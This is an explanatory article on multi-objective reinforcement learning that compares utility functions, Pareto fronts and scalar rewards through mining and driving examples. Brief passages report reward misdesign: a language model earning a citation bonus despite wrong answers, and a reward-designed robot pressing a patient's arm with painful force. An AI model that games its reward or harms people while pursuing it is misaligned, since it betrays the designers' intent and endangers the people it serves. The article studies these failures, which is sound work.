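# Utility in multi-objective decision problems and when a single scalar reward is enough

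## Decision problems with several objectives and the user's utility

In a multi-objective decision problem, people judge outcomes on several quantities, called objectives. For example, a reservoir operator wants to generate power and irrigate fields without flooding the town below, and a patient wants a cure with few side effects. Usually no option does best on every objective, so somebody has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

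Most software for such problems works with a single number. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and it tries to maximize the total reward. Designers with several objectives therefore tend to combine them into one reward before training starts. Sometimes the user loses nothing by this, but in other cases the agent learns a policy that the user would not have picked. Telling these cases apart requires some formal tools.

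### From one reward to a vector of rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such move, and a probability for each starting state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, and where runs have no end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

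return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives immediately and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

With a single reward and a given starting point, any two policies can be compared: either one has a higher value or their values are equal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that when discounted rewards add up over an endless run, some best policy is always deterministic (it takes one action with certainty in each state) and stationary (it depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history). Standard algorithms rely on rewards adding up in this way.

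A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in its reward, which is a vector with one entry per objective. The return of a run is therefore also a vector, which holds the total reward for each objective. The value of a policy is the average of the return vector over many runs.

A small example, adapted from one that Roijers and colleagues give without numbers, shows how this affects comparisons. A mining company must commit its equipment to one of three sites, and the yields are certain. Site A yields 10 kilos of a first mineral and none of a second, so its value vector is (10, 0). Site B yields 10 kilos of the second mineral and none of the first, or (0, 10). A joint site yields 4 kilos of each, or (4, 4).

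Site A yields six kilos more of the first mineral than the joint site and four kilos less of the second, so the two vectors alone don't determine which site is better. Comparing vectors this way gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. One policy ranks above another only if it Pareto-dominates it, meaning that it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. If a fourth site yielded (3, 4), the joint site would dominate it, and the company could rule out the fourth site knowing only that more of each mineral is better. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, which here includes site A, site B and the joint site.

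Dominance between options becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate the probability that one of two arbitrary options dominates the other, assuming independent objectives and no ties. With m objectives it is 1/2^(m−1), which is a half for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten. They also count the Pareto-optimal options in small artificial problems with ten yes-or-no decisions each. Under 5% of the options are Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. Real objectives are seldom independent, and dominance is even rarer when they conflict. An analyst who presents the Pareto front of a twenty-objective problem may therefore barely narrow the choice.

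### The utility-based approach

So the value vectors alone don't determine which policy is best. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a utility function and a rule for when to apply it. The utility function turns a list of scores into a single number measuring how good they are for the user. It can be applied to the rewards of each step, the return vector of each run, or the value vector. The timing makes no difference for a weighted sum, but for other utility functions it can change which policy is best.

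In the mining example, the best site depends on the utility function, even when the vectors stay the same. If the company sells everything at one euro a kilo, its utility is 10 at site A, 10 at site B and 8 at the joint site, so A and B are equally good and better than the joint site. If its only customer needs the minerals in equal parts and has no use for a surplus of either, utility is the smaller of the two amounts. Sites A and B are then worth 0 and the joint site is worth 4, so the joint site is best.

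Roijers and colleagues base their utility-based approach on the premise that whoever selects a policy to run reduces its value vector to a single utility, either with an explicit formula or only in their head. The agent should maximize this utility, so what counts as a solution must follow from what is known about the utility function beforehand. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat ordinary single-reward problems as the special case with one objective and a utility function that returns the score unchanged.

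*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) works backwards from the user's utility to what training must produce. During execution, the user gets the utility of whichever policy is running. The policy with the highest utility must therefore be available at the selection stage, before execution. To ensure this, the earlier training stage must produce a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might still turn out to have. If the designer knows the utility function completely, a single policy is enough.

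Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, turn this into a working procedure:

1. Collect whatever is known in advance about the user's utility.
2. Decide which types of policy the user will accept.
3. Derive from these two what a solution consists of.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds it.
5. If the solution contains several policies, design a way for the user to pick one.

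The types of policy allowed can change which options are on the Pareto front. If the mining company could toss a coin between sites A and B each year, and only its average output mattered, it would get (5, 5), which dominates the joint site. Whether the joint site belongs on the Pareto front therefore depends on whether coin tosses are acceptable. Often they are not. For example, Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines.

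In its weak form, the premise that the user has a utility function requires very little, since one policy runs in the end and somebody must have allowed it. But a single choice is compatible with many utility functions, and the approach needs one that ranks all the available value vectors, including those the user never looked at. There are reasons to doubt that people always have such a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports James Griffin's notion of "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another, however large. A person with such values can still rank the options, but no pair of positive weights reproduces the ranking once the amounts can vary freely. The doubt is stronger for committees and legislatures, which Roijers and colleagues mention as users whose utility is hard to specify because the members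 have different preferences and agendas. Such a group may have no joint utility function until its members negotiate one.

### Taking the Pareto front as the solution

The alternative, which Roijers and colleagues call the axiomatic approach, is to take the Pareto front as the solution from the start and consider the user afterwards. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, describe Pareto dominance as the general criterion of optimality in multi-objective optimization, and designed their algorithm to learn the entire front. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, still give the discovery of the Pareto front as the general goal of the field. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) also presents approximating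 the front as the typical goal, and the user's preference comes in only once the trained system is in use.

For the mining company, the two approaches give different results. The Pareto front contains all three sites. But suppose the company will sell at market prices it cannot foresee, scaled to sum to one, so that the first mineral sells for w and the second for 1 − w. Site A then earns 10w, site B earns 10(1 − w), and the joint site earns 4 at any prices. Since either w or 1 − w must be at least a half, the better of A and B always earns at least 5. The joint site is therefore never the best choice, and the company can rule it out before it knows the prices.

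Dropping one policy out of three saves little, but real problems can have enormous numbers of policies. Hayes and colleagues say the front is typically too large and may take too much computation to find. Designers who aim for it also find it hard to use what they know about the user, and may put much of their effort into policies with very low utility. How much this matters varies from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues name the front as the goal but assume a weighted sum. This makes little difference in their setting because they allow randomized policies, for which they cite a result that weighted sums can reach every point on the front.

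In some problems, the Pareto front is also the right solution under the utility-based approach. This happens when the designer knows only that utility rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, and the user insists on deterministic policies. No dominated policy can then be best. The designer can remove those policies and any duplicates with identical value vectors, but cannot safely prune further, because any remaining policy could be best for the user. Roijers and colleagues point to the Tchebycheff function, which scores a policy by its weighted distance from an ideal point; every policy on the front is best under that function for some choice of weights.

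Even "more is better" is an assumption about the user. In their survey, Roijers and colleagues found it difficult to think of a natural utility function that violates it. Ten years later, Vamplew and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the survey, proposed one for agents that should gather what they need and then stop. Its utility is −|ω − return|, which is highest when the return equals the target ω and falls on either side. They proposed it for a single reward, but with several objectives, a utility of this shape could make a dominated policy the best one, and a method that keeps only the Pareto front would discard that policy.

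### The two steps of a conversion

None of this rules out a fixed scalar reward, a single numerical reward per step that the designer sets before training and never changes. Roijers and colleagues divide the conversion from many objectives to one into two steps. The designer first states the utility function, a formula with weights that turns a value vector into a number. The designer then has to construct an ordinary Markov decision process, with one reward that adds up over time, in which every policy's expected return equals the utility of its value vector. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some scalar reward, which implies that this conversion is always possible.

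When the prices are known, a single scalar reward is easy to define. If the first mineral sells for 3 euros a kilo and the second for 2, the designer gives the agent a reward of 3 for each kilo of the first and 2 for each kilo of the second as it is mined, and the total reward equals the revenue.

A scalar reward is harder to design for the customer who needs equal parts. If one day's digging yields (3, 0) and the next day's yields (0, 3), the stock is (3, 3) and its utility is 3. But if the designer applies the utility formula to each day's yield separately, the agent receives zero reward on both days. A reward that took account of the stock so far could give the right amount, but the stock would then have to become part of the state. Roijers and colleagues warn that this can add so many states that the problem becomes intractable.

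The requirement that returns and utilities agree for every policy is strict. Someone who wants only one good policy could instead require that the policy with the highest scalar return also have the highest utility. A scalar reward that gets the values of many other policies wrong may still be adequate for this purpose.

Designers seldom take the two steps separately. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which designers assign rewards and penalties to events, train the agent, watch what it does, then change the numbers and train again. They object that the designer sees only the policies produced by the rewards tried, and that engineers end up making trade-offs that, in the case of a reservoir, belong to a government. They add that a single number makes the agent's decisions hard to explain afterwards. If a household robot smashes a vase, a scalar value function shows only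 that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have removed nearly all the risk to the vase and added 0.5% to the chance of bumping into the dog. The owner can then dispute the estimate, or accept it and say that a small risk of a bump was worth taking.

Their evidence that hand-tuning a reward can miss better policies comes from two studies of a wet clutch, in which the agent controls a piston so that the clutch engages quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions with various settings and found better policies. This counts against hand-tuning more than against scalar rewards, since the better policies may well maximize some scalar reward that the first team never tried.

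### Six scenarios

Whether converting a multi-objective problem into one with a single scalar reward works depends a good deal on when the user's preferences become available. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also make this point in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three scenarios in which conversion is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

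A public transport system that should reduce both travel time and pollution illustrates the unknown weights scenario. Economists can put a price on lost working time, and pollution credits trade on an open market, so the utility can be expressed in money. But the price of credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. Since the designer doesn't know the full utility function at training time, the system computes a set of policies in advance. Once the day's price is known, the operator only has to look up the best policy in that set.

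In the decision support scenario, the users' utility function is never made explicit. Suppose the transport plan includes a new train line that would block a beautiful view, and nobody can say what the view is worth, before or after training. The users then look at the available policies and choose one, which reflects their utility only implicitly. Roijers and colleagues concede that one could price the view, for instance from the fall in value of the houses that lose it. But they argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives, which is why decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking about preferences. This psychological claim is a reason not to convert the objectives to a scalar reward early, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

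In the known weights scenario, by contrast, the user has stated the utility function in full, and the only possible difficulty is finding an additive reward that reproduces it. This is easy when utility is a weighted sum. When utility is non-linear, as it is for the customer who needs equal parts, the best policy may have to remember what has happened so far or choose at random, and standard single-reward methods no longer apply directly.

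Hayes and colleagues add three more scenarios, all of which cast doubt on whether the user can state a lasting utility function before training. In one, interactive decision support, the agent learns about the environment and the user at the same time. A traveller may find it easy to specify cost and travel time but not comfort, so the system proposes journeys during training and asks the traveller to rank them. The utility function is worked out during this process, so no complete reward exists at the start. In another, the dynamic utility function scenario, the user can state a utility function at any moment, but it changes over time. Their example is military purchasing, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build and a new government with different priorities can make the original reward wrong.

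The review and adjust scenario combines uncertainty with change. The user picks a policy from a set, reviews it before it runs, and may switch to another. The review can also show that the list of objectives was wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in one district of a city and treats pollution as a single objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split the objective into two, one for the whole district and one for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. Changing the weights on the old objectives could not have made this distinction, because the old score measured only total pollution across the district.

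## Known linear weights: the case where a scalar reward loses nothing

Rewarding the mining agent with the market price of each kilo is one case of a method that works for any weighted sum whose weights the designer knows before training. The proof is three lines long.

### The derivation

Let w be the list of weights and r a reward vector. The weighted sum w · r multiplies each entry of r by its weight and adds up the results. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the reward vectors in one run, and let E stand for the average over many runs. A policy's utility is the weighted sum of its value vector:

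utility = w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Weighting an average gives the same number as averaging the weighted quantities, so w can move inside the average:

utility = E[w · (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]

Weighting a sum gives the same number as adding up the weighted terms, so w can also move inside the sum:

utility = E[(w · r₁) + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …]

The last line is the expected return in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the reward at each step is the single number w · r. The states, actions and probabilities stay as they were. As Roijers and colleagues point out, standard methods can therefore solve the problem. The equation holds for every policy, so the scalar problem ranks all policies exactly as the user does. Over an endless discounted run, some best policy is also deterministic and stationary, so the user gains nothing by allowing coin tosses or memory. (If the run has a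 fixed end, the best action may depend on the time left, which then has to be part of the state.)

Suppose the first mineral sells for 3 euros a kilo and the second for 1. One day's digging yields (2, 1) and the next day's yields (0, 4). Paying the agent daily gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and then 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, for a total of 11. Adding up the minerals first gives (2, 5), and 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 is also 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, both calculations give 10.6. Without discounting, if the second day's digging fails half the time, a run is worth either 11 or 7, which averages 9, and the average yield of (2, 3) is also worth 9.

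So it makes no difference whether the designer applies a linear utility to each step, to each run or to the average over runs.

### When utility really is a weighted sum

Goods that the user buys and sells at market prices are the clearest case. The prices are the weights, as long as the user trades too little to move them. Trade can even make a nonlinear utility linear. Without trade, a manufacturer that needs the two minerals in equal parts has no use for ten kilos of the first alone. If it can buy and sell them at 3 euros and 1 euro a kilo, it can sell the ten kilos for 30 euros and buy 7.5 kilos of each. A stock of four kilos of each is worth only 16 euros. The manufacturer should therefore prefer whichever stock has the higher market value, which is a weighted sum.

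A linear utility also implies indifference to risk. A policy that earns 22 euros half the time and nothing otherwise counts the same as one that always earns 11. That may suit a large company with many mines, but not one that a single bad year would bankrupt.

The assumption restricts only how the objectives combine. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) note in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that each component of the reward can itself be a non-linear function of the state. For example, a designer could penalize the square of a vehicle's speed and still add that penalty to the other terms.

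### Weights that change during a run

The derivation assumes that w is the same at every step. Suppose instead that the two prices are 3 and 1 euros per kilo this year and swap next year, and that the company can dig ten kilos of one mineral each year. If it digs the first mineral and then the second, it earns 30 + 30 = 60 euros. In the opposite order, it earns 10 + 10 = 20 euros. Both plans have the return vector (10, 10), so the vector no longer determines the utility.

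An agent that can't tell which year it is also has no good stationary policy. Digging the same mineral in both years earns 40 euros, and tossing a coin each year earns the same on average. If the state includes the year or the posted prices, the agent can earn the full 60, and the designer can still fix the reward in advance with the rule "pay today's price for each kilo". If prices move at random, the state also has to include whatever helps to predict them. This doesn't help when the designer can't yet say what the weights will depend on, for example when the weights become known only after training.

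### Discount factors that differ between objectives

The derivation also applies one discount factor γ to the whole reward vector. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give reasons why objectives might need different ones. Interest rates determine how fast money loses value, while the prices of computer components fall independently of that rate.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) uses procrastination to show what can go wrong. Each day an agent either plays or works. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since the pleasure is mostly in the present. A day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

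| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent repeats the calculation each day with equal weights, it will always decide to play for one more day and end up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

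The mistake is to start each day with equal weights. Seen from the first day, play on day two counts half as much as play on day one, while work counts nine tenths as much. The weight of work relative to play therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every day, from 1 on the first day to 1.8 on the second and about 357 after ten days. If the agent uses the updated weights on the second day, working forever scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so it starts work as planned.

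Pitis proves that no fixed weights can avoid this problem in general. Consider two plans with the same first action, whose values from tomorrow on differ by Δ₁ on the first objective and Δ₂ on the second. Seen from today, the weighted difference is

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

A single reward with a single discount factor γ would instead make it

γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

The two expressions agree only when γ = γ₁ if the plans differ only on the first objective, and only when γ = γ₂ if they differ only on the second. They can therefore agree in both cases only if the two objectives share a discount factor. The full theorem assumes that each objective's ranking and the combined ranking satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the agent ranks tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever they rank equally on every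 objective.

The remedy is to enlarge the state, and in the example adding a count of the days is enough. The designer can use a common discount factor of 0.9, give a reward of 0.3 for every day of work, and multiply the reward for play by 0.5/0.9 each day, so that it falls from 0.50 to 0.28 to 0.15. Play then has the higher reward only on the first day, so the agent plays that day and works every day after. Feinberg and Shwartz likewise reduce such problems to standard ones by adding time to the state. Pitis stores one extra number per objective, which also covers discount factors that vary with the state and action.

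*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that in some problems every stationary policy (one that ignores the time), even a randomized one, falls short of the best value by more than some fixed amount. When there are finitely many states and actions, though, some best policy becomes stationary after a certain time, as it does in this example after the first day.

Pitis also points out that this remedy commits the agent forever to what the user wanted on the first day. Users may reasonably object when their preferences change or when later generations inherit the system. As a compromise, Pitis suggests gradually replacing the old weights with current ones. In one version of the example, the user comes to value a day of play every ten days. If the weights are replaced slowly enough, the agent adopts the new routine after about two weeks, and the plan is still worth 3.105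 under the user's first-day preferences, out of a maximum of 3.200.

### Weights that express what the user wants

Even when the weights and the discount factor are constant, the derivation guarantees the best policy only for the weights the designer enters. When the weights are market prices, anyone can look them up, but for a self-driving car, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one scratched bumper.

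Engineers usually settle such questions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward. All eight had started with a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably.

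Knox and colleagues then used these numbers to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could compute both cars' undiscounted total reward for nine publications, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total.

They also worked out how much risk each reward function tolerates. Suppose a successful trip earns 100, a crash costs 900 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then beats staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. To tolerate only one crash in a million trips, the penalty would have to be about 100 million. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine came from a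 racing game, where road standards don't apply.)

One defence of these low penalties is that, under a heavy penalty, an agent that still drives badly would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They also accept some trial and error, since designers can learn more about what they want by watching an agent, and may then change the reward to match. But they object to redefining the task to suit a particular algorithm that has trouble learning it.

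It is hard to tell from published driving rewards what the designers wanted, but *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with an explicit goal. Thirty people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

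In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each situation was, without working out how much reward the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the ratings seems sensible.

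Trial and error also fitted the rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final one was valid at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study covers one artificial task, and some participants were undergraduates, so the percentages may not apply to professional work. But since an adequate scalar reward existed and the algorithms could learn from it, the failures came from the numbers participants chose.

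*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to help designers choose weights. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a simulated moon lander, trying to match an expert's preferences between pairs of recorded landings. Five participants saw only the total reward of each landing. The other six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. Agents trained on the first group's weights touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the second group. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Both groups found the task laborious, making an average of 50 adjustments without the score and 44 with it.

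Language models can now run this loop, but the weights remain a problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent and revises the function based on the results. Most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. One resulting policy, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

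Hayes and colleagues say that tuning is hard partly because outcomes don't change in proportion to the weights. In the earlier mining example, with prices w and 1 − w, site A is best when w is above 0.5 and site B is best when it is below. Raising w from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change the output, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 cuts the output of the first mineral from ten kilos to zero. An engineer who wants somewhat less of the first mineral can't get it from these three sites by adjusting the weight.

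Sometimes no weights would be right because the user's utility isn't a weighted sum. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a reward that added a bonus for citing evidence to the points for a correct answer, so the model could earn the bonus even when its answer was wrong. A designer who values evidence only in support of correct answers needs a utility in which the value of the evidence score depends on the correctness score.

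### Learning the objectives separately

Even with the right weights, it can help to keep the objectives separate during training. Many algorithms estimate the expected return of each action, assuming the agent follows its current policy afterwards. By the same derivation as above, this estimate is the weighted sum of the estimates for each objective. The agent can therefore learn one estimate per objective and combine them only when it chooses an action.

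According to Roijers and colleagues, the usual argument for doing so is that the separate values may be easier to learn. An estimate of fuel use, for example, can leave out any part of the state that doesn't affect fuel. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some support from image generators trained on three rewards at once, where separate estimates for each reward gave better results on all three than a single shared one.

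Separate estimates also help to explain an agent's decisions, as with the robot and the vase. MacGlashan and colleagues measure how much the agent's choice would change if one component of the reward were missing. A component can make up a large part of the total reward and still have almost no influence on the choice, because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

The drawback is a harder learning problem, with several quantities to predict instead of one. In tests on eight simulated control tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues found that a straightforward version of the method did clearly worse than the standard algorithm. After they changed how the method corrects for overestimated values and handles conflicts between the components' updates, it matched the standard algorithm overall and sometimes beat it.

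Separate estimates also make it easy to recalculate the value of each action when the weights change. Suppose one action has expected returns of (2, 5) and another has (3, 1). At prices of 3 and 1 they are worth 11 and 10, so the first is better. If the price of the first mineral rises to 5, they are worth 15 and 16, and the agent can switch without learning any new estimates. But both estimates assume that the agent follows its old policy after this choice, so it may have to train further to find the best policy for the new prices.

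## Utility per step, per run or on average

Unless utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the best policy can depend on whether the designer applies the utility function to each step, each run or the average over runs. Some of these choices can't be reduced to a fixed scalar reward.

### Three criteria

Let u be the utility function, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on the reward vectors in one run, and E the average over many runs. Mertens and colleagues distinguish three criteria:

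utility of the average (SER) = u(E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …])

average utility (ESR) = E[u(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]

per-step utility (RSR) = E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …]

The letters stand for scalarized expected returns, expected scalarized returns and returns of scalarized rewards. Each name lists the operations in reverse order, so for SER the designer takes the returns, averages them and then scalarizes the result.

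SER suits a user who runs the same policy so often that only the averages matter. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that edits large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. ESR suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once and has to live with the outcome. RSR suits effects that arise within a single step, such as the injury a worker suffers from one high dose of a toxic substance. It also suits car collisions, where the risk of injury rises so steeply with the force of impact that many gentle bumps do less harm than one violent crash.

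The same activity can call for different criteria. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer doesn't mind the occasional late arrival. Early days make up for late ones, so SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should use ESR. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, makes the same contrast for a power station with either an annual or a daily limit on carbon dioxide.

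The power station also shows that the criterion depends on what the designer counts as a run. If a run lasts a day, the annual limit applies to the average over 365 runs, which is usually close to the expected value. If a run lasts a year, the limit applies to a single run, and ESR is the right criterion. The length of a step matters in a similar way for RSR. Suppose a dose of 30 in one day is dangerous and a dose of 15 is nearly harmless. If the designer divides the day into two steps with a dose of 15 each, the reward no longer reflects the danger.

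RSR needs no conversion because the reward the designer gives the agent at each step, u(r), is already a fixed scalar. The other two criteria take more work to convert.

### Where the criteria disagree

For the mining company's customer who needs equal parts, utility is the smaller of the two amounts. A coin flip between sites A and B yields (5, 5) on average, so its utility is 5 under SER. But each flip yields either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so its utility is 0 under ESR. The joint site always yields (4, 4), so its utility is 4 under both. The best choice is therefore the coin flip under SER but the joint site under ESR.

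The gap closes if results add up across runs for the user, but this can take many runs. Suppose the company flips the coin every year and the customer can store the minerals. After one year the average utility is 0. After two years it is 2.5 per year, because the two flips pick different sites half the time. Over ten years it is about 3.8 per year, which is still worse than the joint site. The coin flip overtakes the joint site after 16 years and reaches 4.6 per year over a century.

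The choice of criterion also affects which policies a designer can safely discard. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient who wants an effective treatment with few side effects, and whose utility is the product of the treatment's scores on those two objectives. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A's average scores are (0.5, 0.5), so A Pareto-dominates B on average, and a method that keeps only the Pareto front of average scores would discard B. But A's average utility is 0 and B's is 0.2025, so a patient who will be treated once should choose B.

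Röpke and colleagues propose a larger set, based on comparing whole distributions of outcomes. They exclude a policy only if another policy meets two conditions. First, for any pair of levels, the other policy is no more likely to end with both scores at or below those levels. Second, it has a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken by itself. The set contains the whole Pareto front and treatment B.

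It also contains a best policy for every user who is "multivariate risk-averse", which roughly means that the user would rather do badly on one objective for certain than risk doing badly on both. But a patient who multiplies the two scores isn't risk-averse in this sense. Suppose treatment C gives (0.9, 0.9) or (0, 0) with equal probability. A dominates C by the new definition, so C drops out, even though its average utility for this patient is 0.405, higher than that of A or B. The larger set is therefore less likely than the Pareto front to leave out a user's best policy for a one-off decision, but it can still do so.

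### Why utilities stop adding up

Under ESR and SER, the designer can't simply use the utility of each step as the agent's reward. Roijers and colleagues give an example with the Tchebycheff function. The ideal point is (3, 3), both objectives have a weight of 0.5, and the penalty is the larger of the two weighted distances from the ideal plus 0.01 times their sum.

A run with rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0) has a total reward of (3, 3), which is ideal, so its utility is 0. But each step on its own is 3 away from the ideal on one objective, so each step's utility is −1.5 − 0.015 = −1.515, and the two utilities add up to −3.03.

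Scoring each step separately can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another run earns (1.4, 1.4) twice. Its total of (2.8, 2.8) falls short of the target and has a utility of −0.102, while its two steps have utilities of −0.816 each, which sum to −1.632. An agent that earns the utility of each step would prefer this run to the one that hits the target exactly.

The failure matters for algorithms because most of them rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. An agent can then choose the best action for the rest of the run and ignore what it has already collected. Hayes and colleagues point out that under ESR this separation breaks down:

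max E[u(past + future)] ≠ u(past) + max E[u(future)]

Here "past" is the total reward so far and "future" is the total still to come. The agent's best next action may depend on the past total.

### When the best action depends on the past

Suppose that after its first season the company has either (5, 0) or (3, 3) in stock, with equal probability. In the second season it can add (4, 4) or (0, 5). Utility is still the smaller of the two amounts.

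| Stock so far | After adding (4, 4) | After adding (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (9, 4), utility 4 | (5, 5), utility 5 |
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), utility 7 | (3, 8), utility 3 |

If the company looks at its stock first, it adds (0, 5) in the first case and (4, 4) in the second. Its average utility is (5 + 7)/2 = 6. If it ignores the stock and always adds (4, 4), it gets 5.5, and if it always adds (0, 5), it gets 4. A coin flip between the two options gives 4.75. So under ESR no policy that ignores the past can reach 6.

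Under SER, such a policy can be optimal. The average stock after the first season is (4, 1.5), and a coin flip adds (2, 4.5) on average, for a total of (6, 6). This has a utility of 6, and no policy does better. Only the overall frequency of each option affects SER. A company that misreads its stock report, adding (4, 4) to (5, 0) and (0, 5) to (3, 3), also averages (6, 6) and has an SER of 6, but its ESR is only 3.5, the lowest of any rule here.

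(If the user rules out coin flips, the past matters under SER too. The best deterministic policy that ignores the stock scores 5.5 and the one that looks at it scores 6.)

### A scalar reward for average utility

For ESR there is a general repair. The designer adds the running total on each objective to the state, which makes it an augmented state, and then pays the agent the change in utility at each step. Leave out discounting for now, and let G₀ be the total at the start (zero on every objective), G₁ the total after one step, and so on up to the last step T. The payments in one run are:

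[u(G₁) − u(G₀)] + [u(G₂) − u(G₁)] + … + [u(G_T) − u(G_{T−1})]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is u(G_T) − u(G₀). The average scalar return over runs is therefore the policy's ESR minus the starting utility u(G₀), which is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the ranking. The designer can set this rule before training and never change it, so it counts as a fixed scalar reward, though only on the augmented state.

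In the example, a company with (5, 0) in stock has a utility of 0. Adding (4, 4) earns it 4, and adding (0, 5) earns it 5. With (3, 3) in stock, its utility is 3, and adding (4, 4) earns another 4 while adding (0, 5) earns nothing. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent now makes the right choice in both cases.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. An earlier method also put the running totals in the state but gave the whole utility as a reward at the end. The rewards add up to the same total either way, but with a reward at each step the agent can learn sooner which actions helped. Rewarding each step doesn't always help, though. With the equal-parts customer, for example, an agent that digs only the first mineral for twenty days gets no reward until it starts on the second.

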